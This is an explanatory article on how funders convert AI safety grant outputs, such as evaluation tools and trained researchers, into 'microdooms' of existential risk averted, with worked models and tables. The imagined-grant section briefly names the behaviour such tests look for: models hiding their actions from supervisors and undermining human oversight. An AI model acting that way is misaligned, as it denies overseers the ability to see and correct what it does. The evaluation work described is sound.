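# Converting a research grant's outputs into units of AI existential risk reduced

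## What is being converted, and into which unit

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, and charitable donors fund part of their work. Many of these donors worry most about an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. Existential risk is the probability of such an event. Some funders and researchers, many of them connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good), have tried to express a grant's effect as a reduction in that probability.

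Grants can reduce the probability of catastrophe only indirectly, through outputs such as papers, software and trained researchers. Somebody then has to convert these outputs into an amount of risk reduced. The conversion takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but much of it depends on judgement. It also requires a unit, and people often use the same word for different units.

### An imagined grant and its funders

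Suppose a funder gives a small team $300,000 to build a tool that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The tool consists of a few hundred tasks and the software to run them. An AI company or a government institute runs the tasks on a new model before release, and the scores indicate whether the model can, say, break into a protected network or hide its actions from the people supervising it. If the scores look bad, the company can delay the release or add safeguards.

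Real projects fit this description. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, which closed in April 2025, invited teams to build tests of whether AI agents can automate AI research, attack computer systems or undermine human oversight. By then, government institutes in Britain and the United States had used LAB-Bench and Cybench, two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from an earlier round, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

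A $300,000 grant is small for Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It gave $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. At EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists, $300,000 would be near the top of the range. EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, after more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million and averaging a little over $40,000. Grants from the successor fund typically run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

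Researchers can also seek funding elsewhere. The team behind Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share the cost of projects, built software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants have used to distribute over $100 million. AI companies also offer support. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety work on models that anyone can download. Much of the money comes from a few sources. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) names employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and "Jaan and Dustin", meaning Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

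The sums may soon grow. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has now done so. Only part of that money would go to AI safety, but funders who already struggle to rank small projects would have many more to rank.

### Why a funder might want one unit

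The projects are hard to rank because they are so different. ResearchConnect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a listing for applicants, puts technical research, policy work and capacity building under a single fund. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance also covered research and training programmes in one call. A grant officer with $300,000 left to spend may therefore have to choose between the testing tool, a series of papers and a fellowship for ten new researchers. Someone must decide how many papers are worth one researcher before the officer can compare these projects by counting their outputs.

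Funders can choose projects in ways that take less work, but each has a known weakness. They can score applications on a checklist, but NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that a project with twice the points isn't necessarily twice as valuable. They can look for outward signs of quality, but Lightcone Commons finds very few reliable ones, and even fewer that applicants cannot game. Most often they rely on expert intuition, which works if the experts have good judgement but leaves outsiders little to check.

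A tally of successes would not help much either. The August 2026 announcement *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* warns donors to expect little or nothing from most grants, and an occasional success large enough to make up for the rest. If that is right, a fund with nine failures and one success may have done far better than a fund with five modest successes, and seeing this requires measuring how large each success was. The obvious measure is risk reduction, since all these projects aim to reduce risk. A funder who could say how much risk the tool, the papers and the fellowship would each avert could pick the one that averts the most per dollar, and could turn down a proposal that costs too much for the risk it averts, even with no other proposal to compare it to.

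### The formula and its hard term

Most attempts at the conversion reduce to one formula:

**microdooms averted = outputs × conversion factor × counterfactual adjustment**

A microdoom is a change of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe. The outputs are what the grant directly produces. The conversion factor is a model's estimate of the microdooms per unit of output, and the counterfactual adjustment is a discount for what would have happened without the grant. A grant with several kinds of output needs a separate factor for each. The imagined grant might produce the tool, a paper describing it and two engineers who have learned to build such tests. The evaluator would calculate the microdooms for each of the three and add them up, without counting the tool's effect again under the paper.

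The outputs are easy to count once the grant has ended. Adjusting for what would have happened without the grant takes some investigation, mostly into who else was planning a similar tool and whether the team had other money. If an equivalent tool had a 60% chance of appearing on the same schedule anyway, the adjustment is 0.4.

The discount is harder to set when several parties share the credit. The tool lowers risk only if a funder pays for it, a team builds it and an AI company acts on the results. Without any one of them the effect disappears, so each can truthfully claim all of it, and three separate evaluations would count the same microdooms three times. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here it gives each a third. Computing it properly would require knowing what happens in every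 combination of participants. As a rough substitute, NunoSempere suggests shrinking the estimate in proportion to the number of people the result needed, or the number of steps on the way to it.

An evaluator in medicine or global health would measure the conversion factor with a randomised trial, but nobody can run one for existential risk. As NunoSempere observes, it would mean starting up several copies of the world and trying a different strategy in each. Nor can anyone calculate a rate from past cases, because humanity has not yet suffered an existential catastrophe.

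Waiting to see whether humanity survives will not show whether the tool helped. If the risk is 10% without the tool and 9.9999% with it, a difference of one microdoom, the probability of survival is 90% without the tool and 90.0001% with it. Survivors will therefore have learned almost nothing about the tool's effect. Even if a trial could be run across many worlds, it would need about 1.4 trillion in each arm to detect this difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss.

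Evaluators can study earlier steps, for example by checking whether lobbying gets safety laws passed, or by comparing fellows who barely got into a training programme with applicants who barely missed. NunoSempere considers both and finds that most projects offer too few cases, although a fellowship could pool several years of applicants. Even a clean result from the fellowship comparison would show only that the programme produced more or better researchers. It would not show how far a better researcher lowers the probability of catastrophe, which is the conversion factor.

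Some donors avoid the factor for this reason. The donor behind *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* holds that impact is difficult to measure and that reasonable people disagree about it, so the donor instead forecasts whether a named outsider will, by the end of 2028, take a costly and publicly documented action that relies on the project's work. *Effective Altruism Funds*, a page by the donor-advising organisation Giving What We Can, also says that impact in this field is hard to measure, and gives that as one reason to let specialists choose the grants.

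Evaluators who still want a number have to supply it from judgement. They trace the path from the tool to a safer world, put a probability on each step, and estimate how much the risk would fall if every step succeeded. NunoSempere classes this as subjective Bayesian estimation, in which the numbers express the evaluator's degrees of belief, and places it outside ordinary scientific practice. Other people may reject the numbers, and evaluators who push the method far enough may stop trusting their own. NunoSempere's verdict on direct estimates of risk reduction is "maybe", because they are speculative but allow a straightforward comparison between projects.

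### Microdooms and basis points

The word "microdoom" builds on p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A whole doom would be the difference between certain safety and certain catastrophe. A microdoom, which some writers call a microprobability, is a millionth of that, or 0.0001 percentage points. Other writers prefer the basis point, a unit from finance equal to 0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms. A full percentage point equals 10,000 microdooms.

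Prices convert the same way. A cost of $100 million per basis point is $1 million per microdoom, because each basis point contains 100 microdooms. Some people quote the inverse, risk reduction per dollar, which in this case is 10 basis points per billion dollars. This is one of the prices that the researcher Linch Zhang discussed in 2021. At $1 million per microdoom, the imagined grant would have to avert 0.3 microdooms, a fall in risk of three in ten million, to be worth its $300,000.

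A microdoom is a small probability, but it is large by most other measures. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, so a perfect asteroid defence would avert only about one microdoom over the century. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, one microdoom corresponds to about 8,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

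### Four choices that fix the unit

A figure in microdooms is ambiguous unless its author specifies what counts as a catastrophe, whether the reduction is absolute or relative, what period it covers, and whose probability estimate it starts from.

The narrowest definition of existential catastrophe is extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts with the extinction of the human species and finds two problems with that definition. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction matters. And if beings with comparable intelligence and capacity for well-being took humanity's place, that need not be a catastrophe. Greaves therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". If AI systems killed every human but were themselves intelligent and sentient, and went on to flourish,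 the event would not obviously count as an existential catastrophe under the amended definition.

Greaves then argues that counting only extinction leaves out outcomes that seem similarly bad. A nuclear war could permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to control the whole world forever. Broader definitions therefore count any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Zhang's 2021 definition requires the event to permanently hold that value below 50% of what Earth-originating intelligent life could otherwise have achieved. Under this definition, a permanent dictatorship would count as a full catastrophe if it preserved 40% of the value, but not at all if it preserved 60%.

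Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 4% and the chance of some other permanent loss at 6%, and thinks that a project removes a thousandth of each. The project averts 40 microdooms if only extinction counts and 100 if both do. A project aimed solely at preventing AI-assisted dictatorship might score zero if only extinction counts. Forecasters can say fairly clearly what would count as extinction, and NunoSempere adopts that definition for simplicity. The broad definition covers more of what funders fear, but it requires judgements about how good the future would otherwise have been and whether a loss is permanent. Greaves notes that people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last.

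Writers easily confuse the two definitions. In a talk published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the speaker defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, then cites Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 as its odds over the coming century. But Ord's estimate covers all existential catastrophes, including a collapse without recovery. Popular usage is even looser. Axios reports that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

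Ord's estimate also covers only the coming century, whereas a microdoom in the strict sense is a change in total risk over all of the future. If a project cuts this century's risk from 20% to 19% and every later century is safe, total risk also falls by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. But if each of the next nine centuries carries a 20% risk and all later ones are safe, humanity's chance of surviving those nine is 0.8⁹, or 13.4%. A catastrophe averted this century would then probably be followed by one later, so total risk falls by only 0.134 percentage points, or about 1,340 microdooms. In general, the fall in total risk is the fall in one period's risk multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others.

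The same project is therefore worth over seven times as much to someone who thinks the danger will soon pass. Estimates over a fixed period avoid that dispute, and forecasters find them easier to make, but they measure only part of what most of these funders care about. Many estimates do not define the period precisely. NunoSempere uses a risk of 7% to 30% over what a footnote calls the "vaguely defined medium term", such as the next 100 years.

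A simpler mistake is to confuse absolute and relative reductions. A fall from 20% to 19% is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of 5%. Microdooms and basis points are always absolute. Claims about research are often relative, because it is more natural to think of a testing tool as catching some share of dangerous models than as removing a set number of millionths of risk. To convert a relative reduction into microdooms, an evaluator multiplies it by the starting risk and then by a million.

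Take the claim that a programme of research "cuts AI risk by 1%". If the 1% is relative, the claim means something different to each person who accepts it:

| Starting probability of AI catastrophe | Probability after a 1% relative cut | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 5,000 |
| 25% | 24.75% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.99% | 100 |

If the programme's 1% reduction in risk is relative, someone who puts the risk at 50% credits it with fifty times as much risk reduction as someone who puts the risk at 1%, even though they agree about what the research does. If the reduction is one percentage point, the programme averts 10,000 microdooms whatever the starting risk, and anyone who puts the risk below 1% has to reject the claim as impossible.

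So it matters whose probability is used, and the estimates vary widely. Axios gives 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These numbers also don't all express the same kind of judgement. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A funder who multiplies by that 10% treats it as a more exact estimate.

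A funder can use its own probability, which suits its own decisions but may not persuade its donors, or borrow one from a panel of forecasters. Borrowed figures can be misreported. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a later correction gave the group's 2022 estimate as 25%. If the relative reduction is held fixed, the correction multiplies the number of microdooms by about 33.

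Holding the relative reduction fixed is questionable when the starting probability changes this much. At 99.99%, a 1% relative cut comes to 9,999 microdooms, but a person that pessimistic may well believe testing tools remove far less than 1% of the danger. Someone who starts at 1% may believe that ordinary engineering will deal with most problems and that the tool adds little. An evaluator who puts a new starting probability into someone else's estimate therefore has to ask whether a person with that probability would accept the other numbers.

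## Converting trained researchers: one person's share of the field's effect

The imagined testing project would produce two engineers who know how to build such tests, and the rival fellowship would produce ten new researchers. To include these people in the formula, an evaluator needs a conversion factor for one more person working on AI safety. Most published attempts are top-down, meaning that someone guesses how much risk the whole field removes, then assigns part of that to one person.

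### Dividing the field's effect by its size

NunoSempere built a model of this kind for SoGive, an organisation that advises donors, and published it in July 2026, a few years after writing it. It has four inputs, each a range:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Existential risk that the AI safety community removes | 0.01% to 2% |
| People in the community | 300 to 10,000 |
| Cost per person | $70,000 to $150,000 a year |
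| Average career so far | 3 to 7 years |

Multiplying the last three inputs gives the community's total cost so far. Dividing that cost by the risk removed gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, or $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom. The median is $26.7 million per basis point, or $267,000 per microdoom.

To illustrate with single values, suppose 2,000 people have together removed 0.5 percentage points of risk, or 5,000 microdooms. Each person's share is 2.5 microdooms. If each person has cost $110,000 a year for five years, or $550,000, then one microdoom costs $220,000, close to the model's median.

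The risk figure is not based on data. NunoSempere reasons that the community's effect is not completely insignificant, so it must exceed 0.01%, and that it is definitely below 5%, so 2% is a reasonable upper bound. The headcount has a firmer basis, a 2022 estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which went through the field one employer at a time and arrived at 100 to 800 full-time equivalents. NunoSempere raised the upper limit to 10,000 because the field has grown since then and because some research helps with AI safety without being called AI safety research.

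SoGive's own staff doubted all four inputs. They suspected that the community removes more risk than NunoSempere assumed, that it has fewer people, that each person costs more, and that the average career so far is much shorter. The higher cost per person would make risk reduction more expensive, but the other three changes would make it cheaper, so SoGive's view probably implies a lower cost than the published estimate.

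NunoSempere begins with the whole field, even though a grant pays for particular people, because a large number is easier to judge. To model one researcher directly, an evaluator would have to estimate the chance that the researcher's approach is sound, then the chance that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The product is tiny, and few people have any intuition for whether one in a million or one in ten million is more accurate. Most people interested in the subject can at least form an opinion on whether the whole field has cut the risk by 1%.

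An opinion that is easier to form is not necessarily better founded. The model's upper limit for the field's effect is 200 times its lower limit, a larger ratio than for any other input, and this accounts for most of the width of the final range.

The method also gives everyone the same share, so a funder still has to ask whether the people it would fund are typical. NunoSempere judges that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, probably matches or beats the community's average. It selects participants strictly, concentrates on technical work and seems to attract some of the exceptional people who may account for most of the field's effect.

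In April 2026, *estimates of the expected utility gain of ai safety research* used the same division to work out how many years of life an hour of safety research saves. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5% over five years. That is 25,000 microdooms for the field, or 10 per researcher. In the pessimistic case, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1% over 20 years, which is 0.01 microdooms per researcher.

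Both results depend on the cut being absolute, because the calculation never multiplies it by a starting risk. If the author had meant a relative cut of 5% from a starting risk of 10%, the result of 10 microdooms would fall to 1.

### How many people share the effect

The headcount is the only input that can be checked directly. A count by organisation put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022. The same author repeated the count in September 2025 and found about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. The number in technical research had been growing by about 21% a year.

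People in the field soon found both undercounts and overcounts. The count covered only organisations known for AI safety, so it missed many academics and several Chinese groups. It listed 10 technical staff at one American university centre, but a member put the number at 18. It also listed 25 people at a British centre, though perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work concerned advanced AI.

Other figures are rougher. *estimates of the expected utility gain of ai safety research* puts the field at around 2,000 people, based on several conversations that produced similar numbers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looks mainly at the AI companies and suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Research fellowships were expecting to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone.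 If most of them stayed in the field, the 2025 count would be far out of date.

Much of the disagreement about the field's size is about whom to count. An evaluator can use a narrow or a broad count, as long as the estimate of risk reduction covers the same people. Someone who raises the headcount from 300 to 10,000 by including engineers who make chatbots more reliable should also add whatever those engineers contribute to reducing risk, because otherwise the larger count only shrinks each person's share.

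A reader of the April 2026 estimate asked whether most safety researchers work on making products safe, which may have little to do with extinction. The author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 of the 2,000 do worthwhile work can adjust the numbers. If the field's total effect is held fixed, each of those 200 would receive ten times the average share and the other 1,800 would receive nothing. A funder who could tell the two groups apart would gain a great deal, but the expected share of a randomly chosen person would stay the same.

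### The effect of one more person

Dividing the field's effect by the number of people in it gives the average effect per person. A funder who pays to train somebody new needs to know the marginal effect, the difference one more person makes. There are good reasons to expect the marginal effect to be smaller than the average.

In a 2022 career model, the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would otherwise turn out dangerous. The model divided that chance by the expected number of researchers to estimate one person's share. A reader objected that a community of 500 seems to have much more than half the chance of a community of 1,000. If that is right, the second 500 people add less than the first 500, and a newcomer adds less than the average that the model calculated.

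The usual explanation is that people do the most promising work first. In reply, the author added a correction that counts each extra researcher slightly less than the one before, and set the rate of decline by asking how much worse the odds would be if the community were half its size.

How much less a newcomer adds depends on the curve that links the field's size to the risk it removes. Three simple models, which their author calls extremely naive, all assume a field of 350 people and an AI risk above 20%, but they use different curves and produce very different estimates.

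The linear model assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that every new person contributes equally. That is 100,000 microdooms spread over 9,650 people, or about 10 each.

The logarithmic model builds in diminishing returns. It assumes that a field of the ideal size, which the author sets at 100,000 people, would remove 20 percentage points of risk, and that the risk removed grows with the logarithm of the number of people, N. The curve has to start at one person, because zero has no logarithm:

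**risk removed = 0.2 × ln(N) / ln(100,000)**

At N = 1 this gives zero, and at N = 100,000 it gives 0.2, as required. The effect of the 351st person is the value of the formula at 351 minus its value at 350. Since ln(351) − ln(350) equals ln(351/350), the difference is:

**0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.2 × 0.002853 / 11.513 = 0.0000496**

This is just under 50 microdooms, which the author reports as 49. For any sizeable field, ln((N+1)/N) is almost exactly 1/N, so the effect of one more person is inversely proportional to the size of the field. The ideal size matters much less, because it enters only through its logarithm. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million people lowers the result only from 50 microdooms to 35.

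With the current headcount in so influential a place, the model's 350 people are a problem, since every recent count of the whole field is larger. The same formula gives these results for fields of other sizes:

| People in the field | Risk removed so far (percentage points) | Average microdooms per person | Microdooms from one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 | 291 | 50 |
| 1,100 | 12.2 | 111 | 16 |
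| 2,000 | 13.2 | 66 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 16.0 | 16 | 2 |

In a field of 350 people, the average person has averted about six times as much risk as the next person to join would. In a field of 2,000, it is more than seven times as much. An evaluator who accepted this curve but still used the average would overvalue a new researcher by the same factor.

However, nobody has shown that the curve is logarithmic. In the discussion of the 2022 model, another reader doubted that anyone could specify how talent turns into safety, and thought that returns might increase over part of the range. One brilliant researcher might fail alone where an organisation built around the same ideas would succeed. Someone who thinks that no current approach works would also reject a smooth curve, because they would expect little from seven doublings of the present effort but might have high hopes for a hundred times as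 much talent in the right arrangement.

The models also assume that work done at different times is interchangeable. But early researchers choose the questions that later ones study, which may make a year of early work more valuable, and some research has to be done in sequence however many people are available.

### When a few people do most of the work

The third of these simple models drops the assumption that people contribute equally. It uses a Pareto distribution, a skewed distribution often used to describe wealth, and assumes that 10% of the people account for 90% of the impact. The field of 350 people has removed 10 percentage points of risk in total, or 100,000 microdooms, so the mean is 286 microdooms per person.

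Few people come close to that. The median person averts 31 microdooms, the person at the 80th percentile averts 106, and even the person at the 90th percentile averts only 269.

The mean can be above the 90th percentile because nearly all the impact comes from the top tenth of people. Taken literally, the assumption gives those 35 people 90,000 microdooms, about 2,570 each on average, which pulls the mean far above what almost everyone else achieves. Similarly, if nine people avert 10 microdooms each and a tenth averts 1,000, the mean is 109, and nine of the ten fall below it.

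The mean of 286 is also the author's input. The published percentiles follow a Pareto curve so steep that it would have no finite mean in an unlimited population. The mean is finite here only because the author fixed both the total effect and the number of people.

Whether a funder should use 31 or 286 depends on what it knows about the recipient. The 2022 career model's author argued for the mean because people entering the field don't yet know how good they will be, so their expected contribution is that of a researcher drawn at random, who has a small chance of being exceptional. Another participant in the discussion thought that newcomers can often guess this, since someone with published research and a place on a leading doctoral programme has better prospects than someone with neither.

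If a fellowship's fellows resemble the field as a whole, the mean is the right figure for estimating their expected total effect, but results will still vary greatly between cohorts. A cohort of ten drawn at random has a 35% chance of including nobody from the top tenth of the field, in which case it would achieve only a small part of the expected total.

The model divides the field's total effect by its size, so 286 is an average effect and overstates what a newcomer adds if returns diminish. Combining this with the logarithmic model gives a rough correction. If a newcomer adds 50 microdooms on average, and the ratio of the median to the mean is the same as before, a typical newcomer adds about 5.

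### Reduction per doubling

The reader who criticised the 2022 model also proposed another way to build in diminishing returns. An evaluator assumes that risk falls by a fixed percentage each time the field's cumulative effort doubles. At 5% per doubling, one doubling takes a 20% risk to 19%, the next takes it to 18.05%, and each doubling needs twice as much work as the last. Adding x years of research to a total of E amounts to log₂(1 + x/E) doublings, which is a very small number when x is one person's work. The calculation for one career is then:

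**risk averted ≈ starting risk × reduction per doubling × log₂(1 + x/E)**

In April 2026 a first-year university student used this approach in a career calculator. The student chose modest inputs so that sceptical friends might accept the result as a minimum value for one more early-career researcher.

The calculator starts from a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe. It assumes a research career ends when AI matches all human abilities, around 2033, because by then either AI will do the research or research will come too late to help. A student who graduates in 2029 would therefore work for about 3.6 years.

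New researchers also produce less than experienced ones. The student used data from Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers accounted for 15% of output, or 0.3 times the average per person. The calculator weights each of the first two years of a career at 0.3 and each of the next two at 0.7. For 3.6 years, the total is 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted years, compared with roughly 15,000 for the whole field.

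The last input is a counterfactual adjustment of 30%, for the chance that somebody equally good would have taken the job. The student calls this a judgement. Applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year while the number of working researchers grew by a factor of only 1.25, which supports the figure. But with many applicants for each place, a rejected candidate might have done nearly as well, which would support a lower one.

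The student expressed the result in donations to global health charities, but it converts easily into microdooms:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings added by one career | log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000) | 0.000164 |
| Relative fall in risk | × 5% | 0.00082% |
| Absolute fall in risk | × 7,500 microdooms (0.75%) | 0.061 microdooms |
| After the counterfactual adjustment | × 0.3 | 0.018 microdooms |

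A career comes out at about 0.02 microdooms. With the 25% that later replaced the mistaken 0.75%, it would be about 0.6.

The published result is twice the figure that follows from the stated inputs. The calculator values a career at $13.6 million in donations, which would save 3,400 lives at $4,000 each. It assumes about 90 billion people are at stake, counting future generations at a discount. Dividing 3,400 by 90 billion gives 0.038 microdooms.

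Another published result doesn't match the described calculation either. Lowering the reduction per doubling from 5% to 3% should cut the value by two-fifths, but the student reports a fall from $5.1 million a year to $1 million. The spreadsheet evidently does something the description leaves out. Either way, a career is worth a few hundredths of a microdoom.

The logarithmic model's author had concluded that every reasonable model gives at least one microdoom per career. The calculator's figure is about 2,700 times smaller than that model's 50 microdooms because it uses a lower starting risk, a smaller share of the field's work for each person and a discount for replacement.

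The two models give similar values for research itself. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 0.2 × ln(2) / ln(100,000), or 1.2 percentage points. If the risk starts at 25%, that is a relative cut of about 5%, the same as the calculator's.

That agreement is weak evidence, because neither figure is based on a measurement. The calculator's 5% is the low end of the 5% to 10% range that the critic of the 2022 model offered as an illustration. The student looked for something better, found nothing, and suspected that nobody could currently settle the question.

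It's hard to see how anyone could measure the field's effect on risk by watching the field grow. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people counted in the field rose from 400 to 1,100, which is nearly one and a half doublings. If cumulative effort grew at a similar rate, a reduction of 5% per doubling would have taken a 10% risk down to about 9.3%. Nobody would notice that reduction, because estimates of AI risk differ by far more than this and change with every advance in AI.

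### Spending at the three-billionth dollar

The most detailed published treatment comes from two papers that compare AI safety with preparing for other disasters. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares it with preparing for a collapse of the power grid. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares it with research on foods that people could produce if smoke or dust blocked the sun. The authors work on these rival causes, though two of the four have also published on AI safety.

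Both papers use the same model of AI safety, which builds on earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey of the University of Oxford. Each input has a range, and the model runs many times with values drawn from those ranges. The average values in the 2022 paper are enough to follow its logic.

The researchers combine two estimates of existential risk from AI. The first, about 4%, is a 16% total existential risk over the next hundred years multiplied by the 26% of it that they attribute to AI. The second is a direct estimate of 8%. They give the first estimate two-thirds of the weight, which yields roughly 5.4%, or 54,000 microdooms.

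They next assume that 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the total work would avert a further 3% of the bad outcomes. The 3% is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. Doubling the work would take 500 more researchers, so each would avert an average of 0.006%.

Because returns diminish, the first of those additional researchers achieves more than the average of the 500, by a factor of 1/ln(2), or about 1.4, on a logarithmic curve. The marginal effect is above this average because the average covers people who have yet to join. In the table of field sizes, the average covered people who had already joined, so the marginal effect was below it. An evaluator who borrows an average therefore has to check which people it covers before deciding whether to scale it up or down.

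A new researcher may also attract others. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that each person who joins now eventually adds 2.3 people to the field, including the newcomer, with a range from 0.75 to 5. Multiplying everything together gives:

**54,000 microdooms × 0.006% × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 10 microdooms per career**

The researchers put the cost of a whole career at $6 million, which works out to a little under $600,000 per microdoom. They acknowledge that the followers would need salaries too, and this omission favors AI safety. If each follower also costs $6 million, the factor of 2.3 multiplies both costs and benefits and cancels out, raising the cost to about $1.3 million per microdoom.

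The full simulations give wide ranges. The 2022 paper reports that a dollar increases the potential value of humanity's future by between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total. If an AI catastrophe destroys all of that value, that is $100,000 to $50 million per microdoom. The 2021 paper's range corresponds to $200,000 to $125 million.

These prices apply after the world has spent $3 billion on AI safety, which is also what 500 careers would cost at $6 million each. The researchers considered $3 billion a cautious choice, since donors had pledged over $1 billion by then. With logarithmic returns, the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent, so the billionth dollar would avert three times as much risk as the three-billionth. A price from one of these models is therefore out of date once total spending passes the level the researchers assumed.

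In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues changed the older Oxford model from an average to a marginal calculation. They also raised the model's cost per researcher and dropped one of its estimation methods. Together, these changes roughly doubled the estimated value of a dollar and made the estimate considerably more uncertain.

### What a training grant pays for

These figures all describe careers, whereas a fellowship usually pays for a few months of training. Suppose the funder spends the $300,000 on the fellowship for ten, and three of the ten go on to careers in AI safety that they would not otherwise have had. Under the logarithmic model, with 2,000 people in the field, each career averts about 9 microdooms, so the fellowship averts about 26, at roughly $11,500 per microdoom. With the calculator's figure of 0.061 microdooms per career, before its discount for replacement, the three careers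 avert 0.18 microdooms, at about $1.6 million per microdoom.

Both prices leave out most of the cost, because someone else must pay the three researchers once the fellowship ends. At $550,000 each for five years of work, their salaries come to $1.65 million, more than five times the grant. Including them raises the price to about $75,000 per microdoom on the logarithmic model and over $10 million on the calculator's figures. Leaving the salaries out makes training look far cheaper than a grant that pays researchers directly, although the effect of both may come from the same careers.

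The number of extra careers is uncertain too. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but some of them would have done so without the programme. Even when the programme keeps a fellow in the field, the field gains nobody if an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled the job.

New fellows also need supervision, and hiring managers say that experienced researchers who can provide it are scarce. A model that counts only the number of researchers gives a beginner and a mentor the same value. A funder who agrees with the hiring managers should set a lower factor for beginners, as the calculator does with its weight of 0.3, and should expect more from a grant that adds a mentor.

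## Converting a paper or a tool: following the steps to lower risk

The imagined grant would also produce the testing tool, and valuing it as a share of the field's total effect works poorly. Evaluators can roughly count the people who work on AI safety, but counting tools would give a test that every major developer runs the same weight as one that nobody uses. The usual alternative is to multiply the probabilities of the steps between the tool and a lower risk of catastrophe.

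### How a health funder follows the steps

Funders of medical research and public health do this routinely, and their calculations are easier to follow because most of the quantities are familiar. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives four examples from its Global Health and Wellbeing programmes. Staff measure benefits in a unit equal to the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They count a year of healthy life as 100,000 units and look for slightly more than 2,000 units per dollar spent.

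One of the four grants paid for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug that may also help people with tuberculosis. About 6% of patients on standard treatment die. Staff guessed that a successful drug might cut deaths by a tenth, which is 0.6 percentage points, and worked out the rest as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the drug could help each year, once trials end | forecast eight years ahead | 5.5 million |
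| Patients who would take it | × 60% | 3.3 million |
| Deaths prevented each year | × 0.6% | about 19,900 |
| Years of healthy life saved | × 27 per death | 539,500 |
| Value of one year's use | × 100,000 units | 54 billion units |
| Value of the grant's speed-up | × 1 year | 54 billion units |
| After the chance that the trials succeed | × 40% | 21.6 billion units |
| Return per dollar | ÷ $7 million | about 3,000 units |

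The grant covered only the next trial, at $320,000. The other $6.7 million is a rough estimate of what later trials and the rollout will cost. Dividing by $320,000 alone would have given a return of 67,500, about 22 times as high, but somebody still has to spend the rest to get the benefit. The fellowship in the previous section likewise looked cheap when its price left out the researchers' later salaries.

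More than a year after making the grant, staff changed their minds about several inputs, one of which tripled even though the field had trial records and death counts to draw on. They thought the chance of success should have been nearer 30% and the speed-up nearer three years. They also thought widespread use might take 18 years, whereas they had allowed eight for the trials. If the number of cases keeps falling by 2% a year, as they had assumed, these changes together raise the return from about 3,000 to about 5,700.

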